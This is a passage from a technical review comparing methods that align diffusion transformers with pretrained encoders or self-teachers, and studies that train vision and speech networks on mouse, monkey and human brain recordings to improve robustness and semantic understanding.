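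The disagreement also seems to occur mainly at low noise levels. At t = 0.5, where half of the input is noise, the cosine for HASTE's loss stayed positive, between 0.035 and 0.080, in every measurement from 100,000 to 290,000 steps.

A negative cosine late in training is weaker evidence of harm than it looks. At the minimum of a combined loss, the two gradients have to cancel:

∇L_denoise = −λ ∇L_align

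When training converges, the gradients of the denoising loss and the alignment loss cancel, so their cosine is exactly −1 unless both are zero. Weight decay, or any other extra term that competes at all with the main loss, would show the same drift toward −1. The drift does mean that the denoising loss could fall further without alignment, but we can't tell from it how much further, or whether the images would improve.

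Gradient agreement also depends on the layer. In *Where Should a Diffusion Transformer Meet Its Teacher?*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the 12-layer SiT-S/2 without alignment, then applied REPA to one layer for 25,000 steps. From the 100,000-step checkpoint, aligning layer 12 gave an FID of 80.9 and aligning layer 2 gave 85.1. From the 200,000-step checkpoint, layer 2 did better, with an FID of 71.3 against 75.0 for layer 12. Layer 9 fell between them both times, and the layer with the higher average gradient cosine also had the better FID at each checkpoint. These FIDs were computed from 10,000 images, so they are higher than those usually reported.

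Their method, AdaREPA, builds on this by aligning one layer at each step, favouring layers where the gradients have recently agreed. In SiT-S/2, the favoured layer moved from 9 to 4 and then to 2 during training. AdaREPA never switches alignment off, yet after 400,000 steps it brought SiT-XL/2 to an FID of 7.24, compared with 7.29 for HASTE and 7.79 for REPA. Some of the late conflict may therefore come from keeping the loss at one layer, and moving the loss between layers could be an alternative to switching it off.

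But gradient agreement can also be a misleading guide. *What Visual Generators Need from Teachers* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) branched 14 short runs from one unaligned SiT-B/2. The runs differed in the target, which was taken from DINOv2's layers, or in the student layer matched to it. The rank correlation between gradient cosine and FID improvement was −0.93 when the cosine was measured at 30,000 steps and −0.49 at 50,000. CKA between the student's layer and the target was also negatively correlated with improvement, at −0.85. The gradients agree most where denoising is already teaching the student the same thing, so the encoder has least to add there. Low agreement early in training may mean that the encoder can teach the student something new.

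### Why an encoder could get in the way

Wang and colleagues attribute the late slowdown to what they call a capacity mismatch. An encoder trained for recognition learns to ignore variation that doesn't affect what a picture shows, such as the exact pattern of a red panda's fur, but the generator has to produce that detail. Early in training, the generator's hidden states don't capture even the rough content of a picture, and alignment with the encoder supplies it. Later, the hidden states need capacity for detail that the encoder has discarded, but the alignment loss keeps pulling them back towards the encoder's coarser description.

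They tested part of this account by blurring the images that the encoder saw, which removes fine detail from the targets. Over 200,000 steps of SiT-L/2 training, FID improved almost exactly as much as with ordinary REPA, so the early benefit evidently comes from coarse content. But these runs stopped before the slowdown was expected, so they can't show that missing detail causes it. Testing that would take a longer run with a teacher whose features preserve fine detail.

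Other evidence for the account is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that alignment made a raw-pixel model lose some image detail, but a version that works on compressed images lost none. Wang and colleagues proposed the mismatch for SiT, which also works on compressed images.

A simpler explanation is that the student eventually has nothing left to learn from the encoder, but the alignment loss still constrains it. In the main run by Wang, Chen and colleagues, the mismatch between the student's projected features and DINOv2's had nearly stopped falling by step 104,000. They used that plateau as the signal to phase out alignment, which ended by step 154,000. The resulting SiT-B/2 had an FID of 18.02 at 400,000 steps. A hand-set schedule that ended alignment at step 250,000 gave 17.85, so the exact stopping point made little difference.

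They also measured how much of the encoder's geometry remains in the student after alignment ends. They took the part of DINOv2's last layer that a linear map cannot predict from an earlier layer, and estimated how much of it another linear map could recover from the student's hidden states. On their scale, 1 means the student has none of this content and 0 means it has as much as the best-recovered layer. Alignment lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.44 by step 200,000. Alignment stopped at step 250,000, and by step 400,000 the score had risen to 0.64. The student had lost about two-fifths of what it had gained, and its images were better than those from the run that stayed aligned.

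### How much stopping contributes

HASTE combines early stopping with attention matching, so its results alone don't show which one helps. The ablation on SiT-XL/2 partly separates their effects. The FIDs are for samples generated without guidance.

| Alignment loss | 200,000 steps | 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 14.8 |
| Features only (REPA) | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| Attention maps only | 13.6 | 8.5 |
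| Both, always on | 9.9 | 8.1 |
| Both, stopped at 250,000 | 9.9 | 5.3 |

Attention matching adds a little to REPA at 200,000 steps, but by 500,000 the combination has fallen behind REPA alone. The long-run gain therefore depends on stopping alignment early. The table has no run that uses feature matching alone and stops it at 250,000 steps, so we can't tell whether attention matching had any lasting benefit.

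Wang, Chen and colleagues made that comparison on the smaller SiT-B/2. With feature matching alone, stopping it at 250,000 steps lowered FID at 400,000 steps from 20.40 to 18.83, and from 5.48 to 4.77 with guidance. When they repeated the test at a deeper layer, stopping early lowered FID from 20.86 to 19.32. Each figure comes from a single run, and for differences below about 1.5 the researchers trust only the direction, but FID fell in both tests.

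The size of the effect is harder to determine for SiT-XL/2. In another of HASTE's tables, the always-aligned model has an FID of 5.5 at 400,000 steps, better than the 7.3 of the model whose alignment stopped at 250,000. By 500,000 steps, the always-aligned model has worsened to 8.1 and the other has improved to 5.3. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the checkpoint. Wang and colleagues mention that training oscillated after 250,000 steps.

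Hu and colleagues retrained both methods at four sizes and compared them after 400,000 steps:

| | SiT-S/2 | SiT-B/2 | SiT-L/2 | SiT-XL/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPA, no guidance | 49.65 | 21.96 | 10.04 | 7.79 |
| HASTE, no guidance | 45.32 | 20.78 | 8.43 | 7.29 |
| REPA, with guidance | 23.26 | 5.35 | 2.86 | 2.91 |
| HASTE, with guidance | 18.94 | 5.02 | 2.94 | 3.06 |

Without guidance, HASTE is ahead of REPA at every size. With guidance, it is slightly behind on the two larger models, which people would be more likely to use. Hu and colleagues used the same guidance scale for every model, which may have been too strong for HASTE. Its guided images looked more realistic than REPA's (higher precision) but covered less of the variety in real images (lower recall), as happens with too much guidance.

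SiT-XL/2 still benefits from an encoder when the alignment loss stays on throughout training. Its FID fell from 6.4 at 1 million steps to the 5.9 that Yu and colleagues reported at 4 million, well below the unaligned model's 8.3. "Hinders" here means that the aligned model improves more slowly than it would have if the loss had been turned off partway through training. Without guidance the difference is large, with HASTE reaching 5.3 at 500,000 steps compared with REPA's 5.9 at 4 million. With guidance, both methods reach 1.42, HASTE after 500 passes through ImageNet and REPA after 800.

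HASTE's best-known result, a 28-fold speed-up, was measured with both alignment losses on throughout, so it doesn't show the effect of stopping alignment. HASTE reached an FID of 8.39 after 50 passes through the training data, while the unaligned model reached 8.61 after 1,400. Fifty passes are 250,000 steps, which is when HASTE switches alignment off. Compared with REPA with guidance, the speed-up is only 1.6-fold.

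Developers have nonetheless taken up the advice. Motif Technologies' *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) describes a text-to-video model with 2 billion parameters, trained at increasing resolutions. At 144p, the company aligned it with DINOv2 on still images and then with V-JEPA, a video encoder. From 360p onwards it dropped the alignment loss, citing HASTE and arguing that training was shifting from overall content to fine detail. It also introduced a new text encoder at that stage, so the model's later progress can't be attributed to dropping the loss alone and adds little evidence for HASTE's finding.

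### Targets that the input does not reveal

Alignment can also fail from the start if the student's input doesn't contain enough information to predict the target. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) works out what a student learns in that case.

Let X be the student's input, T the encoder's vector for one patch, scaled to unit length, and u(X) the student's prediction, also of unit length. Training maximizes the average of u(X) · T. Since the student sees only X, this average equals the average of u(X) · μ(X), where

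μ(X) = E[T | X]

is the expected target given the input. A unit vector has the largest inner product with μ(X) when it points the same way, so the best prediction is μ(X)/‖μ(X)‖. A perfect student therefore learns the direction of the encoder's expected features, given what it can see. If X carries no information about T beyond the class label, μ(X) is the same for every input in the class, and so is the best prediction.

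Suppose a class has two equally common images, with targets (1, 0) and (0, 1). A student that can tell them apart reaches an average cosine of 1. A student that can't does best by predicting (0.71, 0.71) for both, which gives an average of 0.71, so the loss rewards it for treating the two images as identical.

The case matters for generators that turn noise into an image in a single pass. Li and colleagues studied generators of this kind that train in two phases. In the first phase, the generators learn to reconstruct real images from a mixture of 20% image and 80% noise. In the second, they receive pure noise and learn to match the distribution of their outputs to that of real images. No real image is then paired with a given noise sample, so an alignment target has to come from elsewhere, such as a random image of the same class.

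Li and colleagues tried 17 ways of aligning the second phase, and all of them reduced variety. Recall, roughly the share of real images that the generator's outputs cover, fell from 0.452 to between 0.149 and 0.252, while precision held steady or rose in 16 of the 17. Some of the targets came from the generator itself. The proof does not cover those, but they also reduced variety. In one run, Li and colleagues switched alignment off after update 750, but recall was still 0.242 after another 1,750 updates.

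Aligning the first phase, where the target is the encoder's representation of the image being reconstructed, helped in all 20 comparisons. The experiments on this phase also tested a target from the right class but the wrong image, which the REPA experiments did not. The table shows results after a short training run. The score averages Fréchet distances over six encoders' feature spaces, and lower is better.

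| Alignment target in the first phase | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 22.10 |
| A random image of the same class (two runs) | 21.62 and 21.47 |
| The same image with its patches shuffled | 19.94 |
| The same image | 18.10 |

Using a random image of the right class as the target gives only 12% to 16% of the full gain. This is good evidence that not just any consistent extra target would work, and it rules out knowledge about classes as the source of most of the benefit. Shuffling the patches, which preserves the image's content but destroys its layout, gives 54% of the full gain.

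For ordinary diffusion training, the proposition implies that REPA can teach little more than class averages near t = 1. *Supply the Global, Supervise the Local* found this for the image-level target. HASTE's gradient conflict appears near t = 0, where the input is almost the clean image and only fine detail remains to be recovered. Alignment probably teaches the most at intermediate values of t.

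Li and colleagues' results on timing are consistent with this. Their score was 17.71 without alignment, 15.89 with alignment for only the first quarter of the reconstruction phase, 15.52 for the first half and 14.79 for the whole phase (lower is better). Stopping early within the phase didn't help, which they suggest is because the phase uses a single high noise level, at which the encoder's features stay informative. But the second phase runs without alignment in every case, so even the full schedule stops aligning the student before training ends.

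### Doing without a foreign teacher

If the encoder's value fades, something simpler might provide the same early help. The regularizer in *Diffuse and Disperse* (2025), called dispersive loss, has no teacher at all. It takes the flattened hidden states zᵢ of all images in a batch, at one layer, and penalizes closeness:

L = log of the average over pairs of exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / τ)

The temperature τ sets how near two images' hidden states must be to count as close. Two images with identical hidden states contribute 1 to the average and two distant ones contribute almost nothing, so minimizing the loss pushes the images apart. The loss doesn't specify which images should end up near each other. The method needs only a single view of each image and adds no parameters. It is much like the teacher-free penalty that would test Subramaniam and colleagues' experiment with a teacher fed noise.

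The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a guided FID of 1.97 for SiT-XL/2 with dispersive loss and 1.80 with REPA. Ordinary SiT-XL/2 reaches 2.06, so spreading the representations out would account for roughly a third of REPA's improvement, though the survey doesn't give the training budgets behind the 1.97 and 1.80 figures. The survey also describes DiverseDiT, whose developers used CKA to compare layers within a network and concluded that REPA and dispersive loss both make the layers more different from one another. Part of REPA's effect may therefore be generic, even though Li and colleagues' random targets recovered little of the gain in their setting.

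Self-alignment uses the student as its own teacher. *No Other Representation Component Is Needed* (2025) observes that a diffusion transformer's features are better in some layers and at some noise levels than at others. Its method, SRA, aligns an earlier layer's features on a noisier version of the image with a later layer's features on a cleaner one. The target comes from a running average of the student's recent weights, so it improves as the student does. After 800 passes through ImageNet, SRA reaches an FID of 1.58 and REPA reaches 1.42, according to the survey.

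Wang, Chen and colleagues trained SiT-B/2 for 400,000 steps in each of their runs. It reached an FID of 35.15 without alignment, 28.84 with SRA, 22.39 with REPA and 18.99 with HASTE, so self-alignment (SRA) gave about half of REPA's gain. They also found that an unaligned student had learned almost none of the features that DINOv2's deepest layers add, even after 400,000 steps. This may explain SRA's smaller gain, since a student can't teach itself features it doesn't yet have.

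Chefer, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis*, tried to remove that limit by changing the task. Their method, Self-Flow, works as follows:

1. It draws two noise levels for each image, and gives one of them to a random subset of patches (at most half) and the other to the rest.
2. The student receives this mixture and predicts the velocity for every patch, as usual.
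3. The teacher, again a running average of the student's weights, receives the same image with every patch at the lower of the two noise levels.
4. A cosine loss trains an earlier layer of the student to predict a later layer of the teacher.

To match the teacher at the noisier patches, the student has to infer their content from the cleaner ones, which should force it to learn how the parts of an image relate. Mixing noise levels without the alignment loss also improved generation slightly, so not all of the benefit comes from alignment.

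Chefer and colleagues argue that external encoders scale badly. They ran REPA with four encoders: DINOv2-B, DINOv2-L, DINOv3-B and DINOv3-H+. DINOv2-B, the weakest, gave the best FID, and DINOv3-H+, the strongest, gave the worst. They conclude that dependence on a fixed external representation creates a bottleneck. But part of the problem may be how REPA matches features. DINOv3-B gave worse results than DINOv2-B under ordinary REPA but slightly better ones under iREPA.

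Self-Flow beats REPA on ImageNet, but the margin is small and the result depends on which baseline it is compared with. The table gives FIDs for SiT-XL/2 without guidance.

| Method | External encoder | Training steps | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | No | 7 million | 8.3 |
| SRA | No | 4 million | 7.27 |
| REPA | Yes | 4 million | 5.89 |
| Self-Flow | No | 4 million | 5.70 |
| HASTE | Yes | 500,000 | 5.3 |

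REPA still has the higher Inception Score, another measure of image quality (157.7 against 151.4). Self-Flow also uses more computation per step. Its teacher is as large as the student, so it adds up to a third to each step, by the earlier estimate that a training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes. REPA's encoder, DINOv2-B, adds only about 4%, because it has 86 million parameters to SiT-XL/2's 675 million. However, Self-Flow doesn't need a separately trained encoder. HASTE, which Chefer and colleagues did not include in this comparison, reached a lower FID with an eighth of the steps. The claim that Self-Flow surpasses external alignment on ImageNet therefore holds when that alignment continues throughout training, but not when it stops partway.

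The case for doing without an encoder is stronger away from ImageNet, which resembles much of DINOv2's training data. Chefer and colleagues trained text-to-image models of about 625 million parameters on 20 million captioned images. Self-Flow reached an FID of 3.61 and SRA, which uses plain self-alignment, reached 3.70, both better than the 3.92 of REPA with DINOv2. Replacing DINOv2 with SigLIP 2 did not improve REPA's score (3.97), even though SigLIP 2 learned from captions. Chefer and colleagues report that Self-Flow converged about 2.8 times faster than REPA on this task and kept improving after REPA levelled off.

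For video, alignment with V-JEPA 2 or with Depth Anything 3, which estimates distances in a scene, gave worse results than no alignment. DINOv2 was the best external teacher, but Self-Flow did better. Chefer and colleagues suggest that relations over time are harder to learn than relations within an image, so a mismatch between the encoder's and the generator's training objectives does more harm in video. The same problem could affect recipes like Motif's, which used V-JEPA early in training, although Motif removed the encoder long before training ended.

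## Brain recordings as the training target

Brain recordings provide fewer and noisier training targets than a pretrained vision encoder, which can compute a target for any image and returns the same vector every time. Researchers have to show each picture or play each story to an animal or a person, so the length of the recording sessions limits the number of targets. The vision experiments below used between 2,880 and about 24,000 images, whereas ImageNet has more than a million. The animal recordings also cover very little of the brain, from about a hundred neurons to several thousand, and a neuron responds differently each time the same picture appears. Researchers also cannot copy a brain's weights or record from an untrained version of it as a control.

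Researchers accept these drawbacks because animals and people recognize objects under conditions in which artificial networks fail. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make a network misclassify the image. Random noise can also greatly reduce a network's accuracy while leaving the image recognizable to people. Most vision experiments with brain recordings have therefore tested whether the student becomes more robust, meaning that it keeps more of its accuracy on disturbed images. Fewer have tested whether it learns faster or classifies ordinary images better.

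### A predictive model as a cleaner teacher

In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) took their target from the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. They showed the mice 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet, each for half a second, while a microscope recorded about 8,000 neurons at once. The mice saw 100 of the photographs ten times each and the other 5,000 once.

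A single showing gives a poor estimate of how similar two images are to the mouse. Write s for the part of the neurons' response that the image determines and n for the noise, which changes from one showing to the next. The noise in two responses is nearly uncorrelated, so on average it adds nothing to their inner product, but it makes both vectors longer. The average cosine between two responses is therefore about

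measured similarity ≈ true similarity × ‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖n‖²)

If noise and signal are equally strong, the measured similarity between responses to any two images is on average half its true value, and individual measurements vary widely around that average. Raw recordings therefore make all images look less related than they are to the animal.

The usual remedy is to train a second network to predict the recordings and use its predictions as the target. Li and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to predict the neurons' responses from the image and the mouse's pupil size, pupil position and running speed. Its predictions contain no random noise, and they separate the effect of the image from that of the animal's movements. For the 100 repeated photographs, similarities from single showings correlated at 0.39 with the average over repeats, while the predicted similarities correlated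 with it at 0.73. The predicted similarities also covered a wider range, which fits the formula, because averaging similarities over repeats removes the scatter but not the shrinkage.

To build the final target, Li and colleagues gave more weight to neurons that responded reliably and that the network predicted well. They then computed the cosine similarity between every two of the 5,000 photographs and averaged the results over eight recording sessions. With tᵢⱼ for the teacher's similarity between photographs i and j, and sᵢⱼ for the student's, the alignment loss for one pair is

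[arctanh(sᵢⱼ) − arctanh(tᵢⱼ)]²

The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so errors there add more to the loss. Li and colleagues chose this relational loss because it constrains the student's geometry more tightly than a trainable linear map to the neurons would.

It could not be known in advance which layer of the student, a ResNet-18, should correspond to V1. Training therefore used a weighted average of the similarities at five layers, with the weights learned along with the network. Nearly all the weight usually went to a single layer, most often the fifth.

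The photographs shown to the mice were not part of the classification task, so each training step used one batch of greyscale CIFAR-10 images for the task loss and a second batch of pairs of these photographs for the alignment loss. The second batch roughly doubled the training time.

### Half the gain from a shuffled target

At the highest level of random noise, the student trained with the mouse target classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for an ordinary student. It was slightly less accurate on images without noise. The gain under noise also appeared with a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, and it grew as the weight on the alignment loss increased.

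Li and colleagues ran three controls. The first shuffled the matrix of mouse similarities. The second replaced it with similarities from a layer of the image classifier VGG-19 that earlier work had found to be the most similar to V1. The third used the raw recordings without the predictive model. All three made the student more robust to random noise than no alignment did, but less robust than the predicted mouse responses did.

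Li and colleagues also measured the smallest perturbation that made each network misclassify an image. The L∞ size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel, and the L2 size is the square root of the sum of squared changes. The table gives medians over 1,000 test images, and higher values mean a more robust network. They did not run this test with the raw recordings.

| Alignment target | L∞ | L2 |
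|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| VGG-19 features | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Predicted mouse responses | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The shuffled target gives about half of the full gain on both measures, although it contains no information about which images the mouse's brain treats as similar. The form of the loss suggests why. The 5,000 photographs make about 12.5 million pairs, far too many arbitrary values for the student to memorize. If the shuffled targets have mean m and variance v after the arctanh step, and a is the student's value for a pair, the average loss for that pair is

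(a − m)² + v

The student minimises the shuffled loss by making every pair of images equally similar. Because both sets of vectors are centred, m should be close to zero, so this loss pushes the images' vectors towards right angles with one another. Dispersive loss does something similar in image generators without a teacher. Noise in the raw recordings also shrinks all the target's similarities towards zero, which may be why the raw target worked less well than the predicted one.

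The other half of the gain depends on the pairing of images with responses, but it may not depend on the mouse's neurons. The predictive model is a convolutional network, so its architectural bias also shapes the target. Li and colleagues treat the shuffled matrix as a stand-in for a poorly trained predictive model, but shuffling removes the bias that a poorly trained convolutional network would still have. A better control would fit the same predictive network to responses paired with the wrong images, which would keep the architectural bias and remove what the mouse's neurons contribute.

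Another possible explanation is that mice have blurry vision. A target based on their responses probably emphasizes coarse structure, and pixel noise disturbs coarse structure much less than fine detail. If so, similarities computed from blurred photographs might work as well as those computed from mouse recordings. Li and colleagues say they don't know which aspects of the neural representation make it useful, and they call this the most important open question.

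The gains against adversarial attacks are also small in absolute terms. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, one brightness step in an 8-bit image is about 0.0039, so even the best student in the table fails after changes of less than one step. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it to classify the attacked images correctly. Li and colleagues cite an L∞ score of 0.029 for a network trained this way, more than eight times their best student's score. They point out that adversarial training takes much more computation and protects poorly against kinds of attack left out of the training, whereas their method was not designed for any particular attack.

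### Recordings from monkeys

Macaque monkeys see more like people do, but recordings from them usually cover fewer neurons. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last main stage of the pathway that recognizes objects. They used an alignment loss based on CKA to train CORnet-S, a student network whose stages imitate those of the primate visual system.

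Safarani and colleagues (2021) trained a VGG-19 to classify images and, at the same time, to predict the responses of neurons in macaque V1. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a review of ways in which neuroscience might make AI systems safer, list the designs and results side by side:

| | Neurons | Images | Alignment loss | Gain in accuracy over the ordinary student |
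|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | about 8,000, mouse V1 | 5,100 | Cosine similarities | 22.5 points under random noise |
| Dapello and colleagues | 188, macaque IT | 2,880 | CKA | 20.9 points (L∞) and 13.3 (L2) under attack |
| Safarani and colleagues | 458, macaque V1 | 24,075 | Prediction of responses | 9.0 points on distorted images |

The attacks on CORnet-S in the table used new images from the same collection that the monkeys had seen. On COCO photographs, from a different source, the gains were 11.1 points for L∞ attacks and 9.6 for L2, so the student kept some of its robustness on images unlike those used in the recordings. But the L∞ attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.001 or 0.002, which is a quarter or a half of one brightness step on the same assumption as before.

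The review's table gives no accuracies on undisturbed images, which makes the gains harder to interpret. If alignment raised accuracy on those images by ten points, much of a 13-point gain under attack would come from better classification overall rather than from greater robustness. If alignment lowered that accuracy, the student would have traded some of it for robustness.

Mineault and colleagues also list a method that uses recordings without any alignment loss. Its developers fitted a fixed first stage to the properties of 102 macaque V1 neurons and put it in front of an otherwise ordinary classifier. Under strong attacks on ImageNet, accuracy rose by 37.1 points for a ResNet-50 and by 18.1 for the older AlexNet. These gains can't be compared directly with those of the alignment methods, which were tested on different images and attacks. Still, the result shows that building knowledge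 about neurons into a network's design can improve robustness without training the network to match recordings.

Two other studies concern the statistics of brain activity more than its exact content. In one, Federer and colleagues (2020) used an RSA loss to penalize mismatches between a VGG network and public recordings from monkey V1. Their paper's title describes the networks as trained to mimic the brain's statistical properties. Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024) report in *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* that the network then responded in a more brain-like way to adversarial noise and to wrong labels in the training data.

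Nassar and colleagues (2020) went further by not requiring any match to individual responses. Earlier recordings from the mouse visual cortex had shown that the variance along successive principal components decays as a power law, whatever the mouse is looking at. According to Guo and colleagues, Nassar's group imposed a similar decay on small convolutional networks, which made them more robust to two kinds of adversarial attack. This constraint controls how widely a set of points spreads in each direction but not which images lie near each other. Its success is consistent with the results from shuffled targets, which also constrain the overall spread of the student's vectors.

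### Co-training with human EEG

Researchers can rarely place electrodes inside people's brains, so Guo and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through the scalp. EEG blurs together the activity of huge numbers of neurons, but it is cheap and safe and follows the brain's response closely in time.

The data came from ten people who viewed 16,540 photographs of 1,654 kinds of object. Each person saw every photograph four times, and the researchers averaged the four responses to reduce noise. The student was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. It continued training on the 1,654 categories while an added branch learned to predict the signal at 17 electrodes and 100 time points, with squared error as the loss. Training adjusted the relative weights of the two losses automatically. This method is point-wise matching with a trainable map, which had several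 layers in most designs, so it constrains the student's own geometry only loosely.

Guo and colleagues tried 24 versions of the prediction branch. They trained each one separately for every participant with three random seeds, which gave 720 students. The most robust version predicted the EEG from the last two of the network's four blocks. Averaged over the stronger attacks, its accuracy on attacked images was 4.4 to 8.0 percentage points higher than that of a ResNet-50 trained only to classify, depending on the type of attack. A version that used only the last block gained 1.2 to 1.9 points. Guo and colleagues do not give a separate figure for undisturbed images. The gains appeared with every random seed, but the researchers described their size as limited.

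Students that predicted the EEG better also tended to be more robust, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.61. The correlation was strongest for EEG recorded about a tenth of a second after the picture appeared. It was also stronger for electrodes over somewhat later visual areas than for those over the earliest areas, although the students predicted signals from the earliest areas best. Guo and colleagues suggest that later stages of visual processing contribute more to robustness.

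However, the correlation is across different network designs. A branch that reads from more blocks can predict the EEG better, and it also lets the extra loss change more of the network. Both could happen even if the content of the EEG were irrelevant to robustness. A better test would compare students of the same design, for instance ones trained on EEG targets with different amounts of added noise.

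The controls give another reason for caution. Students that Guo and colleagues trained on shuffled EEG or on either of two kinds of random numbers also became more robust, although real EEG gave the largest gain. Earlier work with animals had found the same pattern. Guo and colleagues say the pattern deserves further study, and they ask which statistical properties of the signal help the student and whether developers could use those properties directly instead of recordings.

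### A simulation with a robust teacher

Mineault and colleagues point out that the recordings used in these experiments contain responses only to ordinary images, so it isn't obvious why matching them should protect a student against attacked images. To study this, they replaced the brain with an artificial network that was known to be robust and could supply unlimited data.

The experiment used MNIST-1D, a set of short artificial signals that a program can generate in any number. The teacher was a small convolutional network trained adversarially on a large number of signals. The students were trained on much smaller sets. All of them learned from the teacher's labels, and some also matched its similarity matrices at three layers through an RSA loss computed on undisturbed signals.

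Matching improved accuracy on both undisturbed and attacked signals at every training set size. With the smallest set, accuracy under attack was 45% with labels alone and 62% with matching. So a student can acquire robustness from a teacher's responses to ordinary inputs. Mineault and colleagues explain that the student has to adopt the teacher's strategy as well as its answers. One possible mechanism is that a robust teacher responds little to fragile features, such as a faint pattern that happens to occur with one class. Two ordinary inputs that differ mainly in that pattern would then have similar vectors in the teacher, and the alignment loss would penalize a student that separates them.

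Robustness probably accounts for less of the benefit than the simulation suggests. The teacher had learned from far more data than the students, and any good teacher might have passed on some of what it had learned. Accuracy also rose on undisturbed signals, which supports this explanation. The described runs don't include a teacher trained on the same large set without attacks, which would separate the effect of robustness from that of the extra data.

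Adversarial training of the student worked better than matching, reaching 68% in the same comparison. Combining the two added up to one more point, so they seem to be complementary, at least in this small setting. Mineault and colleagues cite scaling laws for adversarial training under which a one-point gain takes about twice as much computation.

In a second simulation, with CIFAR-10 images, the researchers added noise to the teacher's activations. As the noise increased, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared. This supports Li and colleagues' view that raw recordings were too noisy and that a predictive model can make them useful. So a weak result with brain recordings doesn't show that the brain's geometry is unhelpful, because the recordings may have been too noisy for the student to learn it.

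Mineault and colleagues mainly object that most published studies compare a brain-aligned student with an ordinary network that has no defence against attacks. They argue that the relevant comparison for safety is with the best existing defences on standard tests. They also recommend recording how neurons respond to adversarial images, because a robust brain and a fragile network should differ most on these images. They see only limited potential for getting robust networks directly from brain recordings and are more hopeful about learning the principles that make brains robust.

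The brain may not be a more robust teacher at the level of single neurons. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) describes a way to measure how sensitive individual sites in macaque IT are to small, deliberately chosen changes in pixels, and suggests that adversarially trained networks may already be as robust as those sites. If so, people's resistance to adversarial images must depend on more than the robustness of individual neurons, such as how later areas combine the activity of many neurons. Copying the activity of a few hundred IT neurons might then add little to adversarial training.

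### Robust networks that are no more brain-like

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, tested whether robust networks have brain-like features, the converse of the claim that brain-like features make networks robust. They used recordings from two macaques that viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight categories, with 100 neurons per monkey, from IT and from V4, an earlier visual area.

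Their measure compares two systems on one pair of categories at a time, such as cars and chairs. For each system, they find the direction in its activity that best separates the two categories and record where each image falls along it. They then correlate the two systems' image positions within each category and correct for noise. A high score means that the cars closest to the chairs along one system's direction also tend to be closest along the other's. Differences between images that don't change their positions along these directions don't affect the score.

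| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey and the other | 0.57 |
| Monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet | 0.29 |
| Monkeys and 9 adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
| Monkeys and 13 networks trained on larger datasets | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made the networks much more similar to one another but no more similar to the monkeys. They seem to have learned a shared solution that differs from the brain's. Among the 43 ordinary networks, those that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to be less similar to the monkeys (correlation −0.70).

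These results show that a student can become more robust after training on brain recordings without necessarily becoming more like a brain, as the gains with shuffled targets already suggested. Researchers need to test brain-likeness directly, on recordings the student has not trained on, as Guo and colleagues did with their EEG predictions. Brain-like features could still be one of several ways to make a student robust.

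Qian and colleagues had only two monkeys and 100 neurons from each, and their measure covers only the information that a linear classifier uses. Robust networks have done better on other measures. Qian and colleagues cite Feather and colleagues (2023), who generated artificial images that produce the same response in a network as a natural image does. People recognized these images more easily when they came from a robust network. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues that robust networks do not necessarily sort objects as people do, but it cites a study reporting that robust networks predict activity in the human auditory cortex substantially better. Results may therefore depend on the brain area and on what researchers compare.

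### Tuning speech models on fMRI

Researchers have used brain recordings more to improve speech models' understanding than their robustness. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-Tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) start from the finding that pretrained speech models can predict activity in the brain's language areas, but mostly through low-level features of sound. They hoped that training the models on this activity would make them represent more of the meaning.

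The recordings came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Eight people each listened to 27 stories from a radio programme, 6.4 hours in total, while the scanner took an image about every two seconds. Moussa and colleagues kept only voxels that responded reliably when a person heard the same story again, which left 30,000 to 50,000 per person in the auditory cortex and the language areas.

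Brain-tuning, as they call the method, works as follows:

1. A pretrained speech model receives 16 seconds of audio from a story.
2. The method averages the model's output vectors over time and applies a trainable linear map to predict the fMRI signal. It allows for the delay of several seconds between a sound and the change in blood oxygen.
3. The squared error of the prediction trains both the linear map and the model's transformer layers, while the first layers that process the sound stay fixed.

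Training uses no task loss, so only starting from pretrained weights and stopping training early keep the model from losing its other abilities. Because each person's voxels differ, Moussa and colleagues trained a separate model for each participant. They did this with three speech models of about 90 million parameters each: Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and Whisper's encoder.

Brain-tuning improved Wav2vec2.0's and HuBERT's predictions of activity in the later language areas by about 30% on a story held out from training. It did not significantly improve predictions for the primary auditory areas, or Whisper's predictions for the language areas. After brain-tuning, all three models' predictions for the language areas also depended less on low-level features. The researchers measured this by removing the part of each model's representation that could be predicted from a low-level feature, such as the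 sound's frequency spectrum, and checking how much the match with the brain fell.

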